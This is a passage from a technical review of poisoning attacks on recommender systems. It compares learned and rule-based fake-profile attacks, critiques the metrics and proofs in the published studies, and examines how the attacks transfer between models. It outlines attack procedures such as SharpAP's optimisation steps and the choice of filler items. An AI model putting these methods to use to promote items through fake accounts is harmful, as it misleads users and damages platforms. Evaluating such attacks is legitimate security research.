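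In Spattack's own results, the targeting looks less precise in longer lists. In the top 10, the target reached 38% of users outside the group on MovieLens-100K, 12% on MovieLens-1M and 58% on Steam. The groups can also be tiny, because members must have chosen every item the attacker selected. With ten such items on MovieLens-100K, only seven users qualified, so a 100% exposure rate there means the target reached seven people.

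Yan and colleagues tested Spattack against seven defences. The median rule, which replaces the average of the uploaded values with the middle one, was the most effective on the two MovieLens datasets, where it reduced exposure to zero. But it made recommendations less accurate and stopped working once malicious accounts reached about 1%. On Steam, every member of the group still had the target in their top 10 under all seven defences.

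A median over all devices should withstand any minority of false uploads, so its failure is easier to understand if the server takes the median only over the devices that changed a given item. The average Steam user has 31 interactions, and each device samples the same number from about 5,100 other games. If all 3,753 users take part once, only about 23 honest devices would sample an obscure target, while seven or eight malicious devices would always change it. In some rounds, the malicious devices could then outnumber the honest ones for that item.

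### From gradients back to clicks

PipAttack can't be run in its original form against a centralized service, because such a service accepts interactions but not gradients. Ma and colleagues still list PipAttack, FedRecAttack and A-ra beside PoisonRec in their ARLib library. An older copy of the library labelled FedRecAttack a "gradientAttack" and the methods that produce fake profiles "dataAttack". The current list no longer has these labels, and the library's instructions require every new attack to implement a data-poisoning function, and therefore to produce fake interactions.

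Wang and colleagues made this kind of change in their CLeaR experiments, where they adapted FedRecAttack and A-hum to choose discrete interactions instead of continuous gradients. For PipAttack, explicit promotion would be easy to adapt, because the accounts can click on the target. The popularity term is harder to adapt because the attacker can no longer move the target's embedding directly and has to find filler items that will move it during training. This brings back the two-level problem and the need for a surrogate model. The distance term no longer applies, since the accounts upload no gradients to disguise. The attacker also stops receiving the victim's current item embeddings. Scores for adapted attacks on centralized recommenders therefore measure how well their objectives help to choose fake clicks, not how strong the original attacks are against a federated system.

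## What head-to-head tests show about learned and heuristic attacks

Most of the hit ratios quoted so far come from papers that introduce an attack, each with its own data and settings. Tests that run several attacks side by side are a better guide to whether learning helps. Wang and colleagues (2024) compared CLeaR with two rule-based attacks and six other learned attacks. Xie and colleagues (April 2026) ran three rule-based and seven learned attacks as baselines for SharpAP, their method for making attacks transfer better. *Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used twelve learned attacks to test a defence. Two more comparisons come with software libraries that run attacks under shared conditions, one in *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) and the other in the 2024 review by Cheng and colleagues that introduces ShillingREC.

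### Why scores don't carry over between studies

| Study | Fake accounts | Target items | K | Rules tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CLeaR | 1% of users | 10 from the less popular 80% | 50 | Random, bandwagon |
| Xie and colleagues, SharpAP | 1% | 5 at random | 20 | Random, popular, co-visitation |
| Mu and colleagues, Trust-GRS | 5% | 5 unpopular | 50 | None |
| Wang and colleagues, RecAD | Not stated | Not stated | 10 to 100 | Random, average, bandwagon, segment |
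| Cheng and colleagues, ShillingREC | 20% | One per 200 fake accounts, at random | 10 and 50 | Random, bandwagon |

The studies use different versions of MovieLens-1M. The CLeaR tests use 575,281 interactions, more than twice as many as Xie and colleagues use, because the latter keep only five-star ratings. Both give each fake account as many clicks as the average user, which is 95 in the CLeaR tests and 38 in Xie and colleagues' tests.

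Some studies, including the one by Xie and colleagues, also calculate hit ratios by counting users who see any target, while others average over the targets. With five targets, the first figure can be up to five times the second.

The choice of K, the length of the recommendation list, can reverse a ranking of attacks. In the RecAD tests on MovieLens-1M, Leg-UP had the highest hit ratio of any attack at K = 10. At K = 100 its hit ratio was 4.7%, below the 6.6% for the same targets without an attack. In the ShillingREC tests on CiaoDVD, a small set of DVD ratings, AUSH put its targets in no user's top 10 but in 98.9% of users' top 50 when the victim model was NeuMF.

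The choice of targets matters even more. Xie and colleagues ran a separate test on MovieLens-1M, first with five popular films as targets and then with five unpopular ones. Without an attack, a WRMF recommender showed at least one of the popular films to 524 users and at least one of the unpopular films to 16. The strongest existing attack was DDSP, a 2025 method that promotes the targets together with items users already like. It added about 300 users for the popular films and 14 for the unpopular ones.

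Researchers also have to choose settings for every competing attack. Wang and colleagues started from each attack's published settings and searched nearby for better ones. This is reasonable, but the published settings were chosen for other datasets and budgets, and researchers know their own attack best.

### An NDCG higher than the hit ratio

In the CLeaR results, NDCG@50 is higher than the hit ratio (HR@50) in 128 of the 180 combinations of attack, victim model and dataset, which makes one of the two metrics hard to use. A higher NDCG is impossible if HR counts users who see any target, because each such user adds 1 to HR and at most 1 to NDCG, and every other user adds 0 to both.

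If HR is an average over the ten targets, NDCG can be higher, but only up to a point. A user who sees one target in first place adds 1/10 to the hit ratio. For NDCG, the user's credit is 1, and the best possible total for ten targets is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{1}{\log_2(m+1)} \approx 4.54$$

so the user adds 1/4.54, or 0.22. NDCG can therefore be at most 2.2 times the hit ratio. About 100 of the 180 results exceed that limit.

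The most extreme case is the bandwagon attack against LightGCN on Epinions, where the NDCG is 3.62%, about 16 times the hit ratio of 0.23%. Omitting the division by 4.54 from the NDCG calculation could not produce this result. With ten targets, a hit ratio of 0.23% means an average of 0.023 hits per user, so the undivided score would be at most 2.3%.

The paper gives no formula for either metric. It may have averaged them over different groups of users or reported them on different scales. On Yelp, NDCG is higher in only one of 45 results, which suggests that the calculation changed there.

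The two metrics also rank the attacks differently. Against SimGCL on Yelp, CLeaR has the highest hit ratio of the nine attacks but the lowest NDCG. An attack could produce this result by getting more hits near the bottom of the list, but the table isn't enough to confirm this explanation because the metrics are in doubt. It is safer to use only the hit ratios, and only to compare attacks within the same table.

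### CLeaR's own comparison

The next table gives HR@50, averaged over ten runs, for three of the four datasets. The six other learned attacks are AUSH, DLAttack, PoisonRec, GSPAttack, and versions of FedRecAttack and A-hum that produce fake clicks.

| Data and victim model | Random | Bandwagon | Six other learned attacks, lowest to highest | CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douban, LightGCN | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.12–0.16% | 0.23% |
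| Douban, SSL4Rec | 0.19% | 0.34% | 0.58–1.77% | 1.81% |
| Douban, SGL | 0.38% | 0.20% | 0.17–0.69% | 1.01% |
| Douban, SimGCL | 0.58% | 1.19% | 0.55–1.09% | 1.59% |
| Douban, XSimGCL | 0.59% | 0.27% | 0.30–0.72% | 1.00% |
| Epinions, LightGCN | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.11–0.93% | 0.95% |
| Epinions, SSL4Rec | 0.82% | 0.55% | 0.95–5.12% | 5.56% |
| Epinions, SGL | 1.51% | 0.39% | 0.75–2.89% | 4.15% |
| Epinions, SimGCL | 1.17% | 0.37% | 0.61–3.11% | 3.42% |
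| Epinions, XSimGCL | 1.61% | 0.48% | 0.89–4.58% | 4.70% |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 0.20% | 0.23% | 0.20–0.25% | 0.24% |
| MovieLens-1M, SSL4Rec | 0.38% | 0.39% | 0.29–0.43% | 0.46% |
| MovieLens-1M, SGL | 0.21% | 0.29% | 0.30–0.41% | 0.52% |
| MovieLens-1M, SimGCL | 0.40% | 0.72% | 0.33–0.55% | 0.84% |
| MovieLens-1M, XSimGCL | 0.34% | 0.33% | 0.32–0.36% | 0.50% |

CLeaR beat both heuristic attacks in all 20 combinations of dataset and victim recommender, including those using Yelp, and was the strongest attack overall in 19. Its lead over the better heuristic ranged from 4% to almost sevenfold.

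On Epinions, both learned attacks reached more users than random profiles did, but only CLeaR reached many more. Against the recommender SGL, random profiles reached 1.51% of the 75,887 users, or about 1,150. PoisonRec reached 1.64%, about 100 more users, and CLeaR reached about 3,150. These figures count either users per target or users who saw any target, depending on which definition the paper used. It is also unclear how the short fake profiles fitted in all ten targets.

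On MovieLens-1M the numbers are much smaller. Against SimGCL, the bandwagon attack reached about 43 of 6,038 users, PoisonRec 29 and CLeaR 51. All six other learned attacks did worse than the bandwagon attack. Against LightGCN, all nine attacks reached between 12 and 15 users, so the choice of attack hardly mattered. On Yelp, the most successful attack in the table reached about eight of 31,668 users.

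The six other learned attacks have a weak record, scoring below the better of the two rules in 54 of 120 comparisons and tying with it in two. Choosing the better rule after seeing the results favours the rules a little, but random profiles alone beat the learned attacks 36 times. The learned attacks did best on Epinions, where they lost six of 30 comparisons to the better rule, and worst on Yelp, where they lost 21. The table is therefore much stronger evidence for CLeaR than for learned attacks in general.

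CLeaR had an advantage over the heuristic attacks and PoisonRec in this test because only CLeaR knew the victim model and its parameters. The table gives no measure of spread, so small leads may be due to chance. The paper reports two different figures for CLeaR against SimGCL on Douban. If the other figure, 0.99%, is correct, the bandwagon attack had the best result in that row, at 1.19%.

Wang and colleagues also tested two older models that have no contrastive loss. On Douban, which has 2,831 users, random profiles reached about five users of a plain matrix factorization model, and CLeaR reached six or seven. The gap was wider on Epinions with the graph network NGCF, where the hit ratio was 0.37% for random profiles and 1.00% for CLeaR.

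### The 2026 re-run, in numbers of users

Xie and colleagues gave no attacker access to the victim model. The gradient attacks all used a WRMF surrogate, so in the WRMF column of the results, the victim is the same type of model as the surrogate. The next table converts those results for MovieLens-1M, with 6,014 users and about 60 fake accounts, into numbers of people. PGA is the 2016 attack on factorization models by Li and colleagues, and RAPU is a 2021 attack designed for incomplete data.

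| Attack | HR@20 | Users reached | Reported spread, in users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14% | 369 | ±30 |
| Random | 6.20% | 373 | ±42 |
| Popular | 6.30% | 379 | ±24 |
| Co-visitation | 6.41% | 385 | ±18 |
| PGA | 6.72% | 404 | ±12 |
| AUSH | 7.31% | 440 | ±12 |
| CLeaR | 7.41% | 446 | ±12 |
| RevAdv | 7.43% | 447 | ±24 |
| DADA | 7.59% | 456 | ±24 |
| RAPU | 7.61% | 458 | ±18 |
| DDSP | 7.71% | 464 | ±24 |

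Random profiles added four users, far less than the spread of 30 to 42, so in this test they were indistinguishable from no attack. CLeaR reached 76 more users than the clean result and 73 more than random profiles.

Xie and colleagues don't say what the spreads measure. If they are standard deviations over the ten runs, the uncertainty in each average is about a third of its spread. The gap between CLeaR and random profiles is then around five times its uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the spreads instead describe the uncertainty in the averages, the gap is less than twice its uncertainty. In either case, the differences among RevAdv, DADA and RAPU are too small to rank them.

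The clean result in the table, 6.14%, is surprisingly high. Each user's list holds 20 of the 3,232 films, so the average film appears in 0.62% of lists, and five films drawn at random should reach at most 3.1% of users on average. Xie and colleagues say they drew new targets for each of the ten runs, but the clean result would then have varied much more than it did, because a single popular film can raise it sharply. The runs probably shared targets that included at least one popular film. If so, the spreads mostly reflect retraining and are weak evidence of how the attacks would do with other targets.

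The paper also gives inconsistent values for SimGCL's clean HR@20, 1.52% in the main comparison and 2.42% in a second one where the attacker uses a different surrogate. The surrogate cannot explain the difference, because it has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The difference amounts to 54 users, more than the 41 that the strongest existing attack gained on SimGCL in the main comparison.

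The attacks were less effective on larger datasets. On Amazon-book, with a budget of 526 fake accounts, the target items reached 85 of 52,643 users without an attack, 86 with random profiles, 92 with the popular rule, 100 with CLeaR and 101 with DDSP. The learned attacks added only 15 or 16 users, though this was about twice the best rule's gain of 7.

In this study, the best rule beat a learned attack in only six of 105 comparisons across five victim models and three datasets. This count treats the co-visitation attack as a rule, as Xie and colleagues do. Four of the six wins were over AUSH. On Amazon-book with SimGCL, the popular rule beat both AUSH and DADA, but by less than the spread.

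CLeaR did much less well here than in its own paper. It was the best of the seven learned attacks in only one of 15 combinations, while DADA and DDSP were each best in six. This is partly because CLeaR is designed to exploit the contrastive loss, which its WRMF surrogate doesn't have. CLeaR also faced different competitors here, since the main table in its own paper left out RevAdv, RAPU and DADA, although all three already existed.

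### Twelve attacks with almost the same score

Mu and colleagues, who were not proposing an attack of their own, tested twelve learned attacks on LightGCN before applying their defence, with fake accounts equal to 5% of users. Without an attack, none of the target items was recommended to any user.

On Douban, all twelve attacks had an HR@50 between 0.21% and 0.24%. If the dataset was the version used in the CLeaR tests, that is six or seven users per attack. On MovieLens-1M, ten of the twelve fell between 0.18% and 0.24%, or roughly 11 to 14 users. CLeaR was higher, at 0.29%, and FedRecAttack much lower, at 0.04%.

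These attacks choose fillers in very different ways, but they all use hundreds of fake accounts that click the same targets. The simplest explanation for their similar scores is that those clicks on the targets produced most of the effect. Mu and colleagues did not include random profiles, which would have tested this directly. In the CLeaR paper, random profiles reached 0.20% against LightGCN on MovieLens-1M with a fifth as many fake accounts. The two tests used different targets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the fillers in most of these learned attacks helped.

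The attacks' results did differ on Epinions. Seven stayed between 0.19% and 0.22%, and GOAT reached 0.34%. Four others reached between 1.08% and 1.30%: CLeaR, A-ra, FedRecAttack and a two-level optimization attack originally designed for recommenders that share data between sites. Epinions is very sparse, so a good choice of fillers may matter more there. It was also the dataset where learned attacks did best in the CLeaR paper.

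Mu and colleagues then ran A-ra and CLeaR against contrastive models, and hit ratios were far higher, from 1.8% to 9.5%. CLeaR beat A-ra in ten of 12 combinations. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that CLeaR, their attack, is strong against such models, although its scores differed widely between the two studies. Against SimGCL on MovieLens-1M, CLeaR reached 9.5% in Mu and colleagues' test, about eleven times the 0.84% in Wang and colleagues' paper, with five times as many fake accounts.

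### What the shared libraries measured

Researchers built the libraries to provide common conditions. The RecAD results below cover four rule-based attacks and four learned attacks, including WGAN, a generative network that imitates real users. RevAdv appears in the library as AIA.

| Attack | MovieLens-1M, HR@10 / HR@50 | Yelp, HR@10 / HR@50 | Amazon games, HR@10 / HR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% / 2.97% | 1.14% / 3.75% | 0% / 0.03% |
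| Random | 0.50% / 2.28% | 0.78% / 2.14% | 0% / 0% |
| Average | 0.16% / 1.67% | 0.53% / 1.69% | 0.85% / 4.63% |
| Bandwagon | 0.59% / 2.67% | 0.66% / 2.57% | 0.50% / 5.23% |
| Segment | 0.69% / 2.88% | 0.57% / 1.53% | 3.97% / 6.75% |
| WGAN | 0.23% / 1.49% | 1.43% / 2.54% | 16.46% / 20.43% |
| Leg-UP | 0.94% / 2.83% | 0.68% / 1.62% | 18.47% / 22.86% |
| AUSH | 0.71% / 4.34% | 1.35% / 3.93% | 5.83% / 43.92% |
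| RevAdv | 0.78% / 4.59% | 1.87% / 4.65% | 4.41% / 42.78% |

RevAdv and AUSH beat every heuristic attack on all three datasets at every list length, even though they had access to only 20% of the data and the heuristic attacks had access to all of it. Full access gave the random attack little advantage, because it needs at most one average rating. Wang and colleagues also gave RevAdv and Leg-UP larger shares of the data, and both generally became stronger.

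Many of the attacks backfired. On Yelp, all four heuristic attacks reduced the targets' exposure at every list length. The random attack cut the number of users who had targets in their top-50 lists from about 2,050 to 1,170. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the heuristics. The way embeddings train may also explain it. A fake account can push a target away from users whose tastes differ from its own, and its clicks also promote the filler items that compete with the target. But all these comparisons rely on a single result without an attack, reported without a spread, so an unusual run could also be responsible.

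Leg-UP and WGAN backfired too, at K = 50 on both MovieLens-1M and Yelp, so using a learned attack doesn't reliably prevent this. Wang and colleagues think Leg-UP is unstable, a familiar problem with generative adversarial networks, because it trains three networks together.

ShillingREC compared two learned attacks, AUSH and RevAdv, with the random and bandwagon heuristics on three datasets and four victim models. Measured on users' top 50 recommendations, the better learned attack won in 11 of the 12 combinations and tied in the other. Measured on the top 10, a heuristic attack won in three. The clearest case was NeuMF on CiaoDVD, where the bandwagon attack put a target item in the top 10 for 96% of users, compared with 63% for RevAdv.

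On MovieLens-100K with plain matrix factorization, HR@50 was 0.1% for random profiles and 54% for AUSH. With the same kind of model on MovieLens-1M, AUSH raised HR@50 from 0.8% to 45%, but RevAdv lowered it slightly, to 0.6%. Cheng and colleagues allowed one fake account for every five real users, or about 1,200 accounts on MovieLens-1M. In the 2026 test, RevAdv had raised exposure on a matrix factorization model with 60 accounts. Since it failed here with 20 times as many, it was probably poorly matched to the victim model or badly tuned.

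Cheng and colleagues also concluded that SGL is more robust than models without a contrastive loss, the opposite of the result in the CLeaR tests. Their own results are mixed. Random profiles reached fewer users through SGL than through LightGCN on all three datasets, but RevAdv reached slightly more users through SGL on two of them.

In a separate test with star ratings, Cheng and colleagues measured how much each attack disturbed NeuMF's predictions rather than how well it promoted a target. AUSH did the most damage on both MovieLens datasets. On CiaoDVD, random profiles raised the average error from 0.725 to 0.780 stars, while AUSH raised it to 0.746.

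Ma and colleagues list two rule-based attacks, 12 learned attacks and ten recommenders in the ARLib library. The library also includes the code for CLeaR, and Mu and colleagues used the library for their 12 attacks. Sharing code makes results easier to repeat, but an error in that code would affect all of them. ARLib also converts attacks designed for ratings into attacks that use only clicks, which Cheng and colleagues consider unfair to some of them. AUSH, for example, loses the ratings that its generator produces.

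### Minutes instead of seconds

Wang and colleagues timed five learned attacks on Douban, using a computer with one graphics card. CLeaR was the fastest, taking 6 to 15 minutes. The adapted versions of FedRecAttack and A-hum took between 13 and 21 minutes, and AUSH took 22 or 23. DLAttack took 29 minutes for LightGCN and over two hours for SGL.

Xie and colleagues measured similar times on MovieLens-1M with a different graphics card. DDSP took 6.2 minutes, RevAdv 7.8 and DADA 8.7.

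The random rule takes about 8 seconds and CLeaR takes 45 to 120 times as long, but a few minutes of computing is a small expense on datasets of this size. In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues describe knowledge, cost and invisibility as the main constraints on an attacker. Obtaining interaction data for a surrogate and registering dozens of accounts would probably cost far more than running the optimization. The published times also exclude the search for good settings, which can require many complete runs. The difference could matter for larger catalogues, especially for attacks such as DLAttack that build one account at a time.

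### Who runs the comparison

The claim that learned attacks are stronger is open to doubt because their developers usually run the tests. They choose the data, the competing attacks and the budget, and have an incentive to adjust their own attack until it wins. CLeaR's results fit this concern, since it ranked first in 19 of 20 cases in its own paper but in only one of 15 in the 2026 study. A change in what the attacker knew explains some of the drop, but CLeaR's developers had chosen that condition for the original test.

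Researchers who compare other people's attacks have incentives too. Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to five of the learned attacks, so weak baselines would make their improvement look larger. Mu and colleagues needed attacks strong enough to justify a defence. But neither group had much reason to favour one existing attack over another, so their rankings of older attacks are more credible than the developers' own. In the Trust-GRS tests, CLeaR came first on two datasets and tied for first on the third, so its reputation does not depend only on its developers' results. However, that study, like the CLeaR paper, left out RevAdv, RAPU and DADA.

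The libraries are the best answer to the objection because their developers were not introducing an attack. In both libraries, the better of RevAdv and AUSH usually beat every rule, though its lead ranged from almost nothing to several hundredfold. This is good evidence that a suitable learned attack will usually beat a standard rule. The evidence is much weaker for a learned attack picked without testing. AUSH beat both rules in only eight of 20 combinations in the CLeaR paper, but it beat all three in 11 of 15 in the 2026 study.

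The heuristic attacks in these tests are also weak baselines. Random and bandwagon profiles are built without regard to what the target is, and the popular rule that Xie and colleagues used picks 90% of its fillers at random. Only RecAD included the segment attack, which chooses fillers that the target's likely audience enjoys. In the Amazon games test, the segment attack put targets in the top 10 for 3.97% of users, eight times as many as the bandwagon attack and close to RevAdv's 4.41%. Leg-UP, a learned attack, still did much better at 18.47%, but part of the advantage reported elsewhere may come from comparing learned attacks with rules that don't try to choose useful fillers.

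## Whether attacks transfer to other models and datasets

Researchers use "transfer" for three claims. Suppose an attacker trains an attack on MovieLens data with a WRMF surrogate. Profile transfer means that the finished fake profiles also work against another victim model, such as LightGCN. Policy transfer means that the trained policy or generator can produce effective profiles for another dataset, such as Gowalla. Method transfer means that the attack works on Gowalla after the attacker trains it there from scratch.

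An attacker who has a service's data but doesn't know its model needs profile transfer, while one with little or no data from the service needs policy transfer. Method transfer matters mainly to researchers, who want to know whether a result depended on one dataset.

| Study | Profile transfer | Policy transfer | Method transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Six victims | Not tested | One real dataset |
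| Wang and colleagues, CLeaR | Two surrogates, five victims | Not tested | Four datasets |
| Xie and colleagues, SharpAP | Two surrogates, five victims | Not tested | Three datasets |
| Mao and colleagues, IndirectAD | Three victims | Not tested | Four datasets |
| *AlignPoison* | Not tested | Not tested | Three datasets |

### One set of fake profiles, six victims

Tang and colleagues used a WRMF surrogate to build 131 fake profiles for Gowalla, then trained six victim models from scratch on the poisoned data. The victims were WRMF, ItemAE, NeuMF, an item-based filter (ItemCF), Mult-VAE and CML. Mult-VAE is an autoencoder that reconstructs a user's history, and CML scores an item by its distance from the user instead of by a dot product.

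The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to HR@50. Each row uses a different set of five target places.

| Popularity of the targets | WRMF | ItemAE | NeuMF | Mult-VAE | CML | ItemCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 3.91 | 2.25 | 0.77 | 7.25 | 4.36 | 10.56 |
| Next 20% | 2.45 | 0.86 | 2.90 | 1.46 | 2.31 | 5.89 |
| Next 25% | 2.17 | 1.47 | 1.58 | 0.30 | 1.51 | 0.60 |
| Bottom 50% | 1.78 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

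The profiles raised exposure in all 24 cases. For the most popular targets, they worked better on three other models than on WRMF, the model they were built for. For the two less popular groups, exposure rose most on WRMF. How much effectiveness an attack loses on an unfamiliar model therefore seems to depend on how popular its targets are, although the evidence is limited to one set of five places per row.

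The result for CML suggests why fake profiles transfer between models. Tang and colleagues infer that the fake accounts pull the target items' embeddings towards those of real users, which raises the dot product and shortens the distance between them. ItemCF has no embeddings, but the same fake clicks make the target items more similar to the filler items in the same profiles.

### Changing the surrogate

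Some victim models are easier to attack than others, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. To isolate the effect of a mismatch between surrogate and victim, a researcher therefore has to keep the victim the same and change the surrogate.

Tang and colleagues tested whether fake profiles built on one model transfer to others, using popular items as targets. Attacks on WRMF and ItemAE worked best when the profiles were built on the same model. Profiles from ItemAE also worked well on Mult-VAE, perhaps because both are autoencoders. Profiles from WRMF transferred much worse to most victim models when the surrogate was trained with alternating least squares and the attacker's gradient left out how fake clicks change the model during training.

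Xie and colleagues argue that gradient attacks overfit their surrogate. Their main example is the result mentioned earlier, in which RevAdv gained 32% on WRMF, its surrogate, but only 16% to 22% on three other models. Their other results fit this argument less well. For the top 20 on the same dataset, MovieLens-1M, exposure rose by 34% for SimGCL but only 21% for WRMF. On Gowalla, exposure rose by about two thirds for LightGCN and SGL and by 13% for WRMF.

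The test of RevAdv with a second surrogate is better evidence. On MovieLens-1M, when the victim model was WRMF, RevAdv put a target item in the top 20 recommendations of 447 users with a WRMF surrogate and 423 with a LightGCN surrogate. When the victim was LightGCN, it reached 320 users with a LightGCN surrogate and 295 with a WRMF surrogate. After subtracting the users who saw a target without any attack, the gain was about a third smaller for both victims when the surrogate didn't match. These differences are similar in size to some of the reported spreads, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

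A surrogate related to the target model did not always help. SGL adds contrastive learning to LightGCN, yet profiles built on LightGCN reached slightly fewer SGL users than profiles built on WRMF (109 compared with 118). Xie and colleagues suspect that the LightGCN profiles exploited details of its averaging that other models don't share.

Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result for the attacker when they ran CLeaR through surrogates on Douban. The table shows HR@50.

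| Victim | PoisonRec | CLeaR, NGCF surrogate | CLeaR, LightGCN surrogate | CLeaR, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.16% | 0.19% | 0.21% | 0.23% |
| SSL4Rec | 1.46% | 1.66% | 1.71% | 1.81% |
| SGL | 0.44% | 0.84% | 0.89% | 1.01% |
| SimGCL | 1.09% | 1.28% | 1.32% | 1.59% |
| XSimGCL | 0.66% | 0.77% | 0.82% | 1.00% |

CLeaR kept between 77% and 94% of its white-box hit ratio when it used a surrogate in place of the victim model. Against SGL on Douban, which has 2,831 users, the white-box attack reached about 29 users, the two surrogate versions reached 24 or 25, and PoisonRec reached 12. Neither surrogate has a contrastive loss, the feature CLeaR exploits, so the attacker didn't need to copy it.

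Wang and colleagues also conclude that a surrogate closer to the victim's structure works better. LightGCN beat NGCF as a surrogate in every row, but by only one or two people when the victim was SGL. Transfer was also fairly easy in this test, because every victim used LightGCN as its base and NGCF is a graph network of the same family. The test included no plain factorization surrogate like the one in the 2026 study, where CLeaR was much less impressive.

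### SharpAP: preparing for a worse model

SharpAP, which Xie and colleagues published in April 2026, is an addition to existing gradient attacks. It borrows from sharpness-aware minimization, a way of training neural networks so that small changes to their parameters do little harm. SharpAP applies this to fake profiles, which should keep working if the victim's parameters differ somewhat from the surrogate's. Each round has four steps:

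1. Train the surrogate on the real data and the current fake profiles, which gives the parameters $\theta^*$.
2. Find the direction in which a change to these parameters would harm the attack most, and move them a short distance $\epsilon$ that way.
3. With the surrogate in this worse state, calculate how each fake click affects the attack loss.
4. Adjust the fake clicks, keep the highest-valued items for each account, and start again.

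In symbols, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat X}\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^* + \delta), \qquad \delta \approx \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*) \rVert}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the parameters. For a small $\epsilon$, the worst nearby loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the length of the gradient. Suppose one set of profiles has an attack loss of 1.0 and a gradient of length 20, and another has a loss of 1.2 and a gradient of length 4. An ordinary attack chooses the first set because its loss is lower. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the value that Xie and colleagues used, the worst nearby losses are 2.0 and 1.4, so SharpAP chooses the second set.

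The extra step requires only one more gradient calculation per round. On MovieLens-1M, it added 18 seconds to RevAdv's running time of nearly eight minutes.

The next table shows how many real users had at least one of five targets in their top 20, calculated from the hit ratios for RevAdv. Each cell gives the number without an attack, with RevAdv, and with RevAdv plus SharpAP. The surrogate is WRMF throughout.

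| Victim | MovieLens-1M | Gowalla | Amazon-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 369 → 447 → 471 | 156 → 178 → 187 | 85 → 96 → 102 |
| BPR | 177 → 200 → 261 | 191 → 210 → 249 | 61 → 66 → 74 |
| LightGCN | 251 → 295 → 386 | 130 → 217 → 280 | 83 → 90 → 99 |
| SGL | 103 → 118 → 138 | 128 → 212 → 254 | 110 → 116 → 127 |
| SimGCL | 91 → 122 → 141 | 145 → 189 → 213 | 85 → 113 → 124 |

SharpAP raised the hit ratio by only 5% or 6% when the victim was the same type of model as the surrogate. For other victims, the increase was 15% to 31% on MovieLens-1M, 13% to 29% on Gowalla and 9% to 12% on Amazon-book, as one would expect from a method that improves transfer. Xie and colleagues also added SharpAP to RAPU, DADA, CLeaR and DDSP, and it helped in all 75 combinations of attack, victim and dataset. They report increases of 48% for BPR and 27% for WRMF on MovieLens-1M, but these are for RevAdv plus SharpAP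 relative to no attack. Relative to RevAdv alone, the increases are 30% and 5%.

Most of the extra exposure went to items that were already popular. With a LightGCN victim, SharpAP raised the number of MovieLens users reached from 618 to 797 for popular targets and from 47 to 53 for unpopular ones.

SharpAP also helped attackers target one group of users. Xie and colleagues tried to promote items to women on MovieLens-1M while affecting men as little as possible, and measured the difference between the two groups' hit ratios in the top 10. When the target items were popular and the victim model was BPR, SharpAP widened this difference from 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

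With SharpAP, RevAdv has the same hit ratios of 7.83% on WRMF and 4.34% on BPR whether the surrogate is WRMF or LightGCN. Both NDCG figures match as well. Two separate sets of fake profiles are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one pair may be a copying error. The results with the WRMF surrogate don't depend on this possible error.

### Does the victim lie near the surrogate?

Xie and colleagues support SharpAP with a proof that limits how badly an attack can do on the victim. It assumes that the victim's parameters $\theta^v$ lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, and that the gradient of the attack loss changes no faster than a constant $C$ allows. Then

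$$L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^v) \le L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*) + \epsilon \lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*) \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} C \epsilon^2$$

SharpAP reduces the first two terms together. The argument that the models are close is that they learn embeddings from the same data, so their solutions should lie in a limited region.

That argument does not account for rotation. A user embedding of (1.0, 0.2) and an item embedding of (0.9, 0.3) give a score of 0.96. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−0.2, 1.0) and (−0.3, 0.9), and the score is still 0.96. Rotating all user and item embeddings together changes neither the recommendations nor the training loss of WRMF or BPR. But the 90-degree rotation moves this user's embedding by 1.44, almost 29 times the $\epsilon$ of 0.05.

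The distance grows with the size of the model. The version of MovieLens-1M used here has 9,246 users and items. If every embedding had length 1, reversing the signs of all the embeddings would preserve every score but move the parameters by a distance of 192. Training starts from random values, so two runs of the same model need not settle on the same rotation. The assumption has even less meaning for victims whose parameters don't correspond to the surrogate's, such as NeuMF, which has an extra network, or ItemCF, which has no embeddings.

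For models that score by dot product, the proof would still hold under the weaker assumption that some rotated copy of the victim lies near the surrogate. The attack loss depends only on the scores, and the rotated copy gives the same scores as the victim. But Xie and colleagues don't report the distance between trained models, before or after rotating them into alignment, and 0.05 is a very small limit on that distance for models with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

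A plot shows that the attack loss varies more smoothly around the surrogate with SharpAP, though it follows only two random directions through the parameters, and an actual victim may lie in neither. The experiments are good evidence that SharpAP improves transfer, but the proof only weakly explains why. SharpAP may simply steer the attacker away from profiles that work only at one exact setting of the surrogate's parameters.

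### Moving a trained policy to another dataset

None of the five studies trains a policy or generator on one dataset and uses it on another. Most of the attacks would have to be redesigned to do this. PoisonRec's policy outputs item numbers, and the same number could refer to a comedy in one catalogue and a restaurant in another. RevAdv and DADA produce a finished table of clicks on one catalogue, so they have no policy to transfer. A transferable policy would have to describe items by features that both datasets share, such as popularity or position in the user-item graph.

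Attacks that copy users from another site come closer to transferring a learned attack between sites, but in CopyAttack only the data is transferred. The agent still uses the target site's recommender to learn which user histories to copy. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem more directly, but there is far less evidence for this kind of transfer than for profile transfer.

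### IndirectAD: a few accounts and half the data

Mao and colleagues tested a smaller change in the data. They built IndirectAD's fake profiles with a WRMF surrogate and half of a dataset's users, then trained WRMF, ItemAE and Mult-VAE victims on all the users. This tests whether the profiles still work with a different model and additional users, but those users come from the same site. They acknowledge that using data from an unrelated platform might weaken the attack, which they did not test.

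As described earlier, IndirectAD promotes a trigger item that is easier to recommend and pairs it with the target. The attacker minimises

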